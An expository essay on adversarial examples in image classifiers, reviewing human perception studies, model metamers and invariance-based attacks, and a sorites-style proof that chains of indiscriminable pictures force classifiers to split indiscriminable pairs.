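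With a coarser texture such as gravel, a flicker test might reveal the shift. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) lists small shifts among the changes that often impair a network's judgements but not people's. That supports the claim that people would give both pictures the same label, but it doesn't show that they can't see the shift.

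No choice of ε would sort these cases correctly. Tramèr and colleagues alter a photograph of a goldfinch in two ways, each with an ℓ2 norm of 19. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise. They describe the noise as imperceptible, but in a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, it would move each value by about 12 of the 255 steps, which would probably show as grain on a smooth background. The noisy picture still clearly shows a goldfinch, but a classifier that ignored every change of this size would also call the pineapple a goldfinch.

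Replacing the ℓ2 norm with a better distance doesn't easily solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance that always puts two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled picture, so constructing it is as hard as solving the classification problem. Kamberov's distance doesn't meet their condition if the true label changes in the middle of the film, because the dog in frame 501 would be closer to the cat in frame 500 than to most of the other dogs.

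### When the label should change but doesn't

The classifier with twenty switches illustrates the failure that mainly interests Tramèr and colleagues. In an invariance-based adversarial example, a change within the budget ε alters the true label, but the classifier's label stays the same. People must give the new picture another label from the list, so turning a digit into a meaningless smudge doesn't count. Without the budget, any 8 that a classifier mistakes for a 3 would qualify, because it could be treated as a heavily altered version of some genuine 3.

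They made their examples from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. A program took each digit, looked for the closest training picture of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 (an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4), 37% of the program's alterations succeeded and 88% of the handmade ones did. This limit is generous, since it allows the black background to rise from 0 to 0.4 and the white ink to fall from 1 to 0.6.

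The experiment exposed a problem with a defence whose network had been proved to label at least 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under every change within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. On the program's alterations at that budget, the network gave the digit's original label 96% of the time, in line with the guarantee. But it agreed with the people who had looked at the altered digits only 63% of the time, and on the handmade alterations only 12%. The proof is sound, but it shows robustness only in the corrupted-instance sense, where the original label remains the right answer, and the network isn't robust in the error-region sense.

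More robust networks tended to be worse at matching people's new answers. When alterations within a budget of 0.3 changed people's answers, an undefended network's label matched the new answer 33% of the time, while the label from a network adversarially trained for that budget never did. The sample is small because only about a fifth of the program's alterations at that budget changed people's answers. But the same pattern appeared when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with gradually larger budgets.

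These networks still do well on the ordinary test because MNIST contains clues that are more robust than they should be. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good guide to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, even after changes of up to 0.4, but it has little to do with what makes something an 8. Tramèr and colleagues tried to discourage networks from relying on such clues by rotating and shifting the digits during training. The networks then agreed with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still agreed less often than an undefended network.

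If the budget ε exceeds the smallest change that alters a picture's true label, a classifier that is robust within ε must make a mistake. If ε is smaller than that, larger changes that preserve the true label may still fool the classifier. A rule that only indiscriminable inputs must share a label avoids the most obvious version of the first problem. People can see when a 3 has become a 5, so the rule never directly requires those two pictures to have the same label, although it might do so indirectly through a series of tiny steps between them.

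A network can be too sensitive to some changes in its input and not sensitive enough to others, and fixing one problem does not necessarily fix the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains this with linear maps, in which the most and least sensitive directions are independent of each other. For example, suppose a network's first step turns each pair of numbers (a, b) into (100a, 0). This step magnifies changes in a and discards b. Reducing the 100 to 1 removes the excessive sensitivity to a, but changes in b still have no effect.

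### Model metamers

Invariance-based examples change a picture only slightly. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, studied what a network ignores when the size of the change isn't limited. A model metamer is a picture or sound that produces the same activations as a natural one at some stage of a network. To make a metamer, the researchers start with random noise and repeatedly adjust it until its activations at the chosen stage almost match those of the natural picture. The network then gives the metamer and the natural picture the same label. Kamberov's account of indiscriminability for networks comes from this work.

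In the later, larger study, Feather and colleagues tested ten object-recognition networks in two experiments, with 22 and 21 people. Participants saw a natural picture or a metamer and chose one of 16 categories. Their accuracy fell for metamers from later stages, many of which look like noise, and was close to chance (about 6%) for the last ones. The networks recognised the same metamers as easily as the natural pictures. Results were similar for networks that recognise spoken words and for vision networks trained without labels.

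The researchers asked people to name the metamers instead of comparing them with the originals. A network that has learned only to name objects doesn't need to preserve everything that people can see, so a metamer of one dog might reasonably be a visibly different dog. But if people can't recognise a dog in the metamer at all, they can certainly tell it from the original.

Metamers and adversarial Doppelgängers thus test opposite requirements. A classifier has no adversarial Doppelgängers if it gives the same label to all inputs that people can't tell apart. It passes the metamer test if people give the same label to all inputs that produce matching activations in it. A classifier that labels every input "cat" meets the first requirement but fails the second. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that outputs its input unchanged would pass the metamer test, even though it recognises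 nothing.

Improving robustness against ordinary attacks seems to help with metamers, but not reliably. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers more recognisable, while training with random noise of the same size did not. But among 25 vision networks with adversarial training, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Stronger evidence comes from two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust, even though one had much more recognisable metamers than the other.

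Much of what each network ignores appears to be peculiar to that network, because other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers that people failed to recognise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers matched to several networks at once can look natural and be recognisable. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a different search method to find pictures that a standard network's late stages treat as equivalent to an original. These pictures are further from the original than metamers are, but other networks recognise them far more easily. So the experiments show that late stages fail to separate some noise from natural pictures, but not that most of the pictures they fail to separate look like noise.

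### Pictures that keep their label after people lose the object

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the standard attack by keeping the change to a picture above some size while trying to preserve the label. The attack places no condition on the network's internal activations. On CIFAR-10, the changes reached an ℓ2 distance of about 16, equivalent to changing each of a picture's 3,072 numbers by roughly 0.29 of the full range. The network kept the correct label with almost complete confidence. Borji analysed only pictures on which the attack had worked, but it worked nearly every time.

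The direct evidence about people comes from a pilot study with five participants and 260 judgements. They correctly named 85% of the unaltered pictures, 63% at a distance of 5, 37% at 8 and 8% at 16, though the last figure comes from only 12 judgements. This suggests that people stop recognising pictures that the network still labels confidently. Random noise of the same size reduced accuracy about as much, and the sample is too small to show whether the calculated changes are any harder for people than noise.

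Borji mostly uses other networks as substitutes for people. This looks doubtful, because at a distance of 16 a second network still recognised 48.5% of the pictures, while the participants recognised 8%. The detection results don't depend on this comparison. Two detectors based on the network's output flagged none of the altered pictures. A third, which measured how unusual the internal activations were, flagged all of them, but it flagged none once the attack was adapted to account for it.

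Borji also reports that adversarial training doesn't help, because the attack succeeded every time on a network with a robust accuracy of 45%. But the attack counts as successful whenever the network gives the same label to a picture far from the original. If the original shows a frog, a very different photograph of a frog could meet that condition, and the network would be right to keep the label. The metamer experiments suggest that pictures made for a network with adversarial training might be easier to recognise, but the pilot didn't test this, because its five participants saw pictures made for an undefended network.

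Most of the unrecognisable pictures would not be invariance-based adversarial examples under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, because people did not see a different object in them. At a distance of 16, participants chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. A classifier that has to pick one of ten labels has no correct answer for such a picture, so keeping the old label is no worse than switching to another. Its response can count as a fault only if a better one is available, such as reporting low confidence or declining to give a label.

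## What people can tell apart in experiments with adversarial images

Researchers often call adversarial images imperceptible without testing them on people. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested this claim for six "unrestricted" attacks, which place no ℓp limit on the change to an image. Three of the attacks alter colours. SemAdv, for example, shifts the hue and saturation of a whole photograph. The other three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, to generate an altered version of the photograph.

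The researchers recruited 346 people online, excluding anyone who failed a colour vision test. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, all from the same attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The pictures appeared one at a time, without the original for comparison.

Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data rule out an average gap of more than 0.2 points, in either direction, between ratings of altered and real pictures. An ordinary significance test can show that people rate altered pictures lower, but if it finds no difference, the study may just have been too small. No attack came close to passing the equivalence test. Pictures altered by AdvPP, the least conspicuous attack, averaged −0.52, while the same participants gave real photographs 0.59. For NCF, the most conspicuous, the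 averages were −1.69 and 1.03. The attacks had to fool a network with adversarial training, and subtler changes might have been enough to fool a less robust network. AdvPP fooled the network on only 8% of the photographs, and NCF on 92%.

The researchers also looked for a link between how real an altered picture looks and how well it transfers, meaning how many other networks it fools. They ran the pictures through four more classifiers and counted the wrong labels. Within each attack, the rank correlation between this count and a picture's average rating was close to zero, from −0.16 to 0.08. This suggests that a picture's ability to fool other networks is unrelated to its ability to fool people, but the test could easily have missed a moderate link. For SemAdv, 92% of the pictures fooled none of the four networks, so the counts barely varied, and the NCF pictures averaged fewer than two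 ratings each. A seventh attack, designed to transfer, also failed the equivalence test with 50 new participants. Its pictures had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.49 for real ones, and it fooled the target network on only 3.6% of the photographs.

These ratings measure whether a picture looks altered on its own. They don't measure whether people can tell it from its original or whether they still name the same object. If someone convincingly recolors a red car blue in a photograph, the result looks real and everyone still calls it a car, but anyone can tell it from the original. One of the diffusion attacks, ACA, produces entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, so they would not be Doppelgängers even with perfect ratings. Poor ratings are more informative, because a picture that is indiscriminable from its original should look just as real. Unless the attacks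 happened to succeed mainly on photographs that already looked odd, gaps of more than a point mean that people could have told many of these pictures from their originals.

### Spotting an altered picture

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) measured how often people noticed adversarial changes to images. People almost always missed changes made under the smallest norm limits but caught larger ones with some consistency. They conclude that robustness to the smallest changes matters more than the field's usual focus on a limit of 8/255 suggests, because a person checking the images would not catch them.

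*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents an attack on models that handle both pictures and text. In its first user study, people looked at 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures in random order and labelled each "perturbed" or "clean". They identified 42% of the altered pictures when the ℓ∞ budget was 16 brightness steps, and 27.4% when it was 8. The researchers infer that 58% of pictures altered with the larger budget would pass a human check, even when people know to look for changes.

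That fairly describes what a human checker would let through, but it doesn't show how well people could see the changes. Someone who labels 27% of all pictures "perturbed" at random will catch about 27% of the altered ones. Measuring sensitivity requires comparing the share of altered pictures people flag with the share of clean pictures they flag by mistake. With the smaller budget, people also made more mistakes about the clean pictures, so they may have been close to guessing.

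### Seeing a difference between two pictures

A viewer who has the original at hand can look for differences without knowing what an unaltered picture should look like. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes adding noise to photographs of a person to prevent image generators from learning the person's face from a few examples. Its user study used 30 pairs of face photographs at each noise budget, with an original and an altered copy in each pair. Participants performed at chance level at a budget of 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255.

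A success rate of 60.8% is well below the conventional threshold of 75%, so at 8/255 people had some information about which picture was which, but not much. Chance performance at 4/255 doesn't prove that they had none. A person with a true success rate of 55% would get 16 or 17 of 30 pairs right on average, which looks like guessing. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), a brain-imaging study, used a pilot discrimination test to confirm that its small perturbations were below the threshold for noticing noise, but people can still do better than chance below that threshold.

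Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, measured much smaller effects by using far more people. They showed participants two altered copies of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked which copy looked more like a certain kind of object, such as a cat. The budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps. The researchers ran three versions of the experiment:

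- With 389 participants, the photograph already showed a cat. One copy had a perturbation that made networks more confident that it was a cat, and the other had one that made them less confident.
- With 396 participants, the photograph showed something else. One copy had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right.
- With another 389 participants, the photograph again showed something else. One copy had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and the question alternated between the two.

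In every version, people chose the networks' favoured copy slightly more often than chance. Averaged over the four budgets, the excess was between 3 and 7 percentage points. It grew with the budget but was reliable even at 2 steps. In the cat-or-truck design with a budget of 2 steps, people's choices matched the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the pictures.

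With the mirrored perturbations, people may have picked whichever copy looked more distorted. A control experiment found that people did see more distortion in the copies with the original perturbation. But this can't explain the cat-or-truck results, because people's answers about the same two copies changed with the question.

Even a bias as small as 52% rules out strict indiscriminability for at least some of these pairs. If two pictures have exactly the same effects on a viewer, nothing about them can lead her to favour one, so over enough trials her choices would split evenly. A bias is evidence of a difference even if she insists that the two copies look identical, because a cautious viewer will say "I see no difference" whenever the difference in her internal responses is small. A forced choice removes that option, so a small difference can still tip her answer. The experiment compared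 two altered copies with each other, not with the original. But strict indiscriminability is transitive, so if both copies were strictly indiscriminable from the original, they would also be strictly indiscriminable from each other.

The pairs may still be indiscriminable by other standards. Someone who is right only 52% of the time doesn't know the answer on any one occasion, so the bias is consistent with indiscriminability under Williamson's definition. But it doesn't establish indiscriminability, because people were asked which picture was more like a cat. Someone may see that two pictures of an omelette differ and have no idea which is more like a cat. People may therefore be much better at telling the copies apart than 52% suggests, especially at 16 steps.

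To test for adversarial Doppelgängers directly, an experimenter would mix pairs of pictures that a classifier labels differently with pairs of identical pictures, and ask people only whether the two pictures in each pair are the same. The face study's pairs come closest to this, but the noise in them was meant to disrupt image generators, not to change a classifier's label.

### Naming the object

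Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether people would name the wrong object after a brief look at a perturbed picture. They allowed perturbations of up to 32 steps, which people can notice. Their 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns, and then chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. The researchers had calculated the perturbations on ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blur of peripheral vision, to push every picture towards the wrong label of its pair.

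People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on control pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. Turning the perturbation over keeps its size and texture, but it no longer lines up with the picture underneath. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues, who report what appears to be the same experiment, put the average increase in the error rate at between 4 and 9 percentage points.

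In another condition, both labels offered were wrong. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. People picked the targeted label more often than chance, which damage to the picture alone would not explain. The bias was significant among the fastest third of responses but not the slowest third.

Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally still name the original object. Their evidence is mostly the printed examples, which readers can check for themselves, and an email survey of 13 participants about one picture of a spider. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people unlimited time to sort the cats and dogs. The error rate was 13.5% on the adversarial pictures and 8.9% on the controls, so extra time didn't remove the effect completely. They accept that a perturbation this large may hide details that people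 need. At 16 steps, people made relatively few mistakes when they named single pictures.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a far larger effect on people's answers than the experiments above by calculating the perturbations on networks with adversarial training. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of nine kinds of animal. The perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of at most 30. Spread evenly, a norm of 30 would change each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture by about 20 brightness steps. With a suitable network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the perturbation aimed at a particular animal, people named that animal about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

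These results changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so they don't depend on an unusually short glimpse. The pictures may contain enough of the new animal that naming it is a reasonable answer. In that case the perturbation has changed the picture's true label, as far as people determine it, and a network that gives the new label is correct under the error-region definition.

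In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found the same problem within the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They attacked a highly robust network on all 10,000 test pictures and collected the 2,629 altered pictures it misclassified. Three members of the research team labelled these pictures and then the unaltered versions. Their published average implies that they labelled about 64% of the altered pictures correctly, roughly a quarter below their result on the unaltered ones. Some of the pictures were hard to label even before the attack, since the three also got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions wrong.

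From these results, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would correctly name 90.46% of all 10,000 altered pictures. The estimate assumes that people would correctly name all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, so it is probably too high for this set of pictures. It also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack was aimed at the network. An attack aimed at people might cause many more mistakes, but nobody can calculate a gradient through a person's brain to design one.

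The researchers counted a picture as valid if two of the four raters, one of which was GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They classified 727 of the pictures as invalid. In 39% of these, most of the human raters gave the same wrong label as the network. A calculated change of eight steps can apparently turn a tiny picture of a horse into something else, although an even change of that size can't turn a truck into a frog.

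Three raters from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and a larger group might recognise more of the pictures. Still, the finding weakens the usual assumption that no change within 8/255 can alter the true label. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid pictures, the same network's measured robustness rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Other experiments ask people to guess what label a machine gave a picture. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can do this reliably for a wide range of pictures, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this, reporting that people agreed with the machine only weakly and that agreement varied greatly between people and pictures. It attributes the agreement it did find to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short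 list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance. Many of these pictures look obviously strange, so the dispute has little bearing on indiscriminability. But the criticism applies to forced-choice experiments in general, because a short list of answers can make a guess look like recognition. Veerabadran and colleagues largely avoid the problem by taking both copies from the same photograph.

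### How well distances predict what people miss

Perturbations of the same size, as measured by a norm, can differ greatly in how easy they are to see. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* shows this in its second user study. Ten participants each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 steps. The researchers told them that exactly half of the pictures were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the remaining two.

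Since all 40 pictures were altered and everyone had to pick 20, these percentages had to average 50%. They rank the attacks by visibility but don't measure how many altered pictures people would have noticed. The ranking still shows that changes within the same budget can differ greatly in visibility. The ℓ2 norm is no better at predicting which object people will name. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 30 changed anywhere from almost none to nine in ten of people's answers, depending on the network that produced them.

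Researchers have designed many measures meant to match human vision better. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches in two pictures, and MS-SSIM repeats the comparison at several scales. LPIPS compares the activations that the pictures produce in a neural network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Mantiuk (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, tested 34 such measures against three basic facts about vision. First, the faintest contrast that people can see depends on how fine the pattern is. Second, a busy background can hide a pattern that would be visible on a plain one (masking). Third, fine and coarse patterns of equal physical contrast look about equally strong once they are well above the threshold of visibility.

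LPIPS and MS-SSIM predicted masking, which matters for adversarial noise because the same perturbation may be obvious in a clear sky and invisible in grass. SSIM gave too much weight to fine patterns, so using it to search for invisible changes would tend to rule out fine-grained noise that people can't see. MS-SSIM reduces this fault. Almost none of the measures reproduced the constant appearance of clearly visible patterns, but this matters less here because it concerns differences people have already noticed.

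*MAME* (2025) ran a stricter test based on human thresholds. It altered pictures in several ways, each derived from a stage of a neural network, and increased every change until people could just detect it. To people, the resulting pictures all differ equally from their originals, so a measure that matched human thresholds would give them all the same score. Instead, the scores from LPIPS and DISTS, another measure based on a neural network, followed the same overall trends across conditions as the contrast of the difference between the pictures. For changes of this kind, there is little sign that the learned measures do better than simply measuring how strong the change is.

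Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 measures, including SSIM, MS-SSIM and LPIPS, with their participants' ratings of individual pictures. TOPIQ, a learned measure of picture quality, did best overall. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv and 0.27 for one of the diffusion attacks, but below 0.14 for the other four attacks and slightly negative for one of them. Noise in the ratings can't fully explain these differences, because pictures from SemAdv and AdvPP each had about nine or ten ratings, yet the correlation for AdvPP was only 0.10. A combined ranking from eight automatic measures, most of which compare whole collections of pictures, put NCF first, although people found it the easiest to spot.

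This comparison is somewhat unfair because the 15 measures calculate how far an altered picture is from its original, while the participants judged how real the picture looked without seeing the original. A measure could correctly give the convincingly repainted car a large distance and still fail to predict its rating. The low correlations show that these measures can't replace people in judging whether a picture looks real, but are weaker evidence about whether people can tell two pictures apart.

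An AI model that rates the picture alone, as the participants did, avoids this mismatch. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, the altered pictures and much the same instructions. It gave negative ratings to 95% of the NCF pictures but only 29% of the AdvPP pictures. Its average rating for the AdvPP pictures was 0.50, compared with −0.52 from people, so it was least reliable on the changes that people also found hardest to spot.

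Norms remain useful for the smallest changes, because people mostly miss differences of one or two brightness steps, whatever the pattern. From about four steps (4/255) upwards, visibility depends increasingly on the pattern, the background and the viewing conditions. A measure calculated only from the two image files can in principle account for the pattern and the background, but not the viewing conditions.

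## Why a chain of indiscriminable inputs forces a change of label

A person may miss a change of one brightness step in a picture, and then miss another, but a few hundred such changes can turn the picture into a completely different one. A chain is a finite sequence of inputs in which each is indiscriminable from the next. If a classifier gives the two ends of a chain different labels, it must also give different labels to two neighbours somewhere along it:

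1. A chain joins x to y.
2. The classifier gives every member of the chain exactly one label.
3. The classifier gives x and y different labels.
4. Therefore two neighbours in the chain, which are indiscriminable, have different labels.

To prove this, start at x and read the labels in order until one differs from the label of x. This happens at y at the latest. The input just before the change has the same label as x and the next one doesn't, so these two neighbours are adversarial Doppelgängers.

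Kamberov gives this proof and a second one, which takes the last member of the chain that has the same label as x. The two proofs can give different pairs. If the labels run cat, cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, the first proof gives the second and third inputs, where the label first changes, and the second gives the fourth and fifth, because the fourth is the last "cat". Kamberov adds that one can choose the pair so that one member has the label of x, the other has the label of y, or both. With more than two labels, a pair that satisfies both conditions may not exist. In a chain labelled cat, fox, dog, no two neighbours have the labels "cat" and "dog".

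If the ends of a chain have different labels, repeated halving quickly finds two neighbouring inputs that also have different labels. The middle input must differ in label from at least one end, so at least one half of the chain has ends with different labels. Keeping such a half each time reduces a chain of 1,000 steps to a single pair of neighbours in ten halvings.

### A scale from 100 to 200

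Suppose a woman can tell two lights apart only if one is at least 1.1 times as intense as the other. She can easily tell 100 from 200, but she can't tell neighboring lights apart in the chain 100, 109.1, 118.9, 129.7, 141.4, 154.2, 168.2, 183.4, 200, because each of its eight steps multiplies the intensity by 2^(1/8), or about 1.09. Seven equal steps would not be enough, because each would multiply the intensity by about 1.104 and she would notice it.

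A classifier that labels lights below 150 "dim" and the rest "bright" gives different labels to lights at 141.4 and 154.2, which the observer can't tell apart. If the cutoff is 160 instead, the same happens to lights at 154.2 and 168.2.

Kamberov proves the general case for any range between two positive values on a scale that follows Weber's law. As before, w is the ratio at which a difference becomes noticeable. The number of jumps from x up to y is the smallest whole number n for which y is less than wⁿx. If one jump is enough, x and y are indiscriminable. If y is n + 1 jumps away, any value between y/w and wⁿx is indiscriminable from y and at most n jumps from x. Adding y to a chain from x to such a value gives a chain from x to y, so by induction a chain joins every pair of values in the range. With w = 1.1, going from 100 to 200 takes eight jumps, since 1.1⁷ is about 1.95 and 1.1⁸ is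 about 2.14.

Kamberov calls the set of all inputs that chains can reach from a given input an elementary set. Here the whole range is one elementary set, so any classifier that uses two or more labels on it has adversarial Doppelgängers. Each of those labels is assigned to at least one Doppelgänger. For example, on any chain from an input labelled "dim" to an input with another label, the first change of label is between a "dim" input and its indiscriminable neighbour.

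The proof requires steps that do not shrink towards zero. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, imagine Alex, who is asked about a rule for calling numbers "close to 1". She agrees that any number below the cut can increase slightly without changing its label, but says the size of the increase can depend on the number. Someone who starts at 100 and keeps moving half the remaining distance towards a cut at 150 passes through 125, 137.5 and 143.75 but never reaches 150. The chain of lights does cross the cut, because the viewer's smallest noticeable ratio does not depend on where the classifier's boundary lies and is still 1.1 there.

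The argument doesn't need a numerical scale, or even a distance between inputs. Dzhafarov (2016), in *A note on the reverse mathematics of the sorites*, states a more general theorem in which every input has one or more "vicinities", sets of inputs that count as close to it. Two inputs are connected if, whichever vicinity one picks for every input, a finite series of the chosen vicinities, each overlapping the next, leads from one to the other. If a rule gives two connected inputs different responses, some input has no vicinity on which the response is constant. Kamberov's result follows if each input has just one vicinity, consisting of the input and its Doppelgängers. Dzhafarov shows that the general theorem requires axioms beyond those of computable mathematics, but for a given finite chain, reading the labels in order is enough to find the change.

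### The sorites paradox

One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. Adding one grain to a number that doesn't make a heap doesn't make one either. It seems to follow that a million grains don't make a heap. This is a paradox because the premises seem true but the conclusion is plainly false. The second premise expresses what philosophers call tolerance, the principle that if a vague word applies to one thing, it applies to anything that differs from it only slightly.

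The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a "line-drawing" version, which has the same form as the chain argument. A man with one hair is bald, and men with enough hairs are not, so for some number n, a man with n hairs is bald and a man with n + 1 isn't. This is hard to accept for "bald", because the way people use the word doesn't seem to fix such a number. A classifier does violate tolerance, and this is easy to accept because anyone can enter 141.4 and 154.2 and see the label change.

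Some logicians try to keep tolerance. *Rough concepts* (2019) mentions a logic in which tolerance holds for vague words and modus ponens, the rule for inferring B from A and "if A then B", is also valid. To avoid the paradox, such a logic has to limit how many of these inferences one can chain together, but the choice of logic doesn't change the labels a program returns.

Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov recommend asking how a person or device consistently responds to a pile of sand, instead of whether the pile really is a heap. In their example, Aliya may answer that it is a heap, something else, both, or neither. "Heap" may be vague, but she definitely gives one of these four answers for each pile. Under this approach, it is contradictory for every two neighbouring piles in a series to get the same answer while the piles at the ends get different ones. But every two neighbours can match while the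 ends don't, because matching need not be transitive. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov think people often confuse the two cases.

Williamson, whose definition of indiscriminability Kamberov uses, holds that vague words have sharp boundaries, which people cannot locate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks that speakers' dispositions to use a word fix its boundary, but that nobody can know all those dispositions or exactly how they fix it. A classifier also has a sharp boundary, but people can locate it by testing inputs. If the boundary is a single cut between 100 and 200, ten well-chosen tests narrow its position to within about 0.1.

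Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov use a similar procedure against Williamson. They can't see how someone could accept that a consistent rule has a boundary but deny that anyone can find it. Their argument works for a rule that someone can query as often as they like. It is less convincing for the word "bald", because on Williamson's view the word's meaning depends on a whole community of speakers, and no single speaker's answers settle where its boundary is.

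If Williamson is right about "cat", the film that turns a cat into a dog has a definite last frame that shows a cat. A perfectly accurate classifier then gives that frame and the next one different labels, both correct, although the two frames are indiscriminable and so are adversarial Doppelgängers. This is consistent with Kamberov's assumption that indiscriminable inputs have the same true label, because he makes it only for well-defined problems, in which a classifier can use every label without giving different labels to any indiscriminable pair.

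Other philosophers deny that there is one correct boundary. Supervaluationists consider every acceptable way of making a vague word precise. Each way gives the film a last cat frame, so they accept that there is one, but they deny that any particular frame is definitely the last one. Several networks trained on the same pictures might likewise change label at different frames. But anyone who uses one of those networks gets its boundary, which gives two particular adjacent frames different labels.

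Raffman holds that a vague word has many equally permissible stopping places. Among ballerinas listed from oldest to youngest, one competent speaker may stop saying "old" at 33 and another at 32. Each stopping place is arbitrary, and neither speaker is mistaken. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov also think that such boundaries are arbitrary. They compare the belief in a correct boundary to the belief that a newborn baby already has a right name because she will eventually be given one. In their view, people find the sorites persuasive partly because they can't justify any particular boundary and conclude that there can't be one. Someone who has to put the cut between "dim" and "bright" at either 150 or 151 has no good reason for either choice, but can still choose. So splitting an indiscriminable pair doesn't by itself show that a classifier's boundary is in the wrong place.

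### From cats to dogs

Kamberov proves that if chains of indiscriminable inputs join all the inputs, every classifier with two or more labels has adversarial Doppelgängers. He does not construct a chain between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog, so the result applies to photographs only on the assumption that such chains exist.

It is easy to build a plausible chain between two digital pictures of the same size. If one picture fades into the other in 255 equal stages, no colour value changes by more than one brightness level per stage. People mostly miss changes that small. If the change at some stage is still visible, the chain can instead change one colour value by one level at a time. Turning one CIFAR-10 picture into another this way takes at most 3,072 × 255 = 783,360 steps. If people can't see any of these changes, chains join every pair of pictures of that size.

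These chains exist only on the looser readings of "indiscriminable", which are based on a 75% threshold or on what a person can know on one occasion. On the strictest reading, indiscriminability is transitive, so no chain could join a clear picture of a cat to a clear picture of a dog.

A more practical objection is that these chains pass through pictures that nobody normally sees. Halfway through the fade, the picture is a double exposure, and changing one pixel at a time produces a patchwork of cat and dog. Leaving out such pictures can break a chain. For example, if no light has an intensity between 130 and 150, the step across the gap is a ratio of about 1.15, which the viewer would notice, so a cut at 140 splits no indiscriminable pair.

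Some chains consist entirely of ordinary things. *The Sorites is nonsense disguised by a fallacy* describes 1,000 cards painted from one pot. The pot starts with a litre of red paint, and about a millilitre of yellow is added before each new card. The first addition raises the share of yellow by about 0.1 percentage points, and the last by about 0.025. The first card is red and the last is clearly orange. A colour classifier that labels photographs of the first card "red" and of the last "orange" must change its label somewhere in the row.

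A chain of ordinary photographs can also lead from a cat to a dog. Suppose the two animals sit at opposite ends of a sofa and a camera pans slowly from one to the other, taking so many frames that nobody can tell any frame from the next. The frames in the middle show parts of both animals, or only the sofa. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" has to switch somewhere, and in those frames neither label is clearly better. An attacker can submit a double exposure even if nobody would take one, but probably gains little from changing the label of a picture that people have no firm opinion about.

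### Comparing lights in other ways

A viewer who has all nine lights can tell neighbours apart indirectly, by comparing both with a third light in the chain. A light of 118.9 matches 109.1 but not 100, so she can work out that 100 and 109.1 are different. Near the top of the scale, she can use a dimmer light as the third. For example, 168.2 matches 183.4 but not 200, so 183.4 and 200 are different.

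If indirect discrimination counts, the nine lights are not a chain. A chain would need steps too small for real observers to tell apart even indirectly. But the classifier still changes its label between 141.4 and 154.2, and someone who sees only those two lights cannot tell why.

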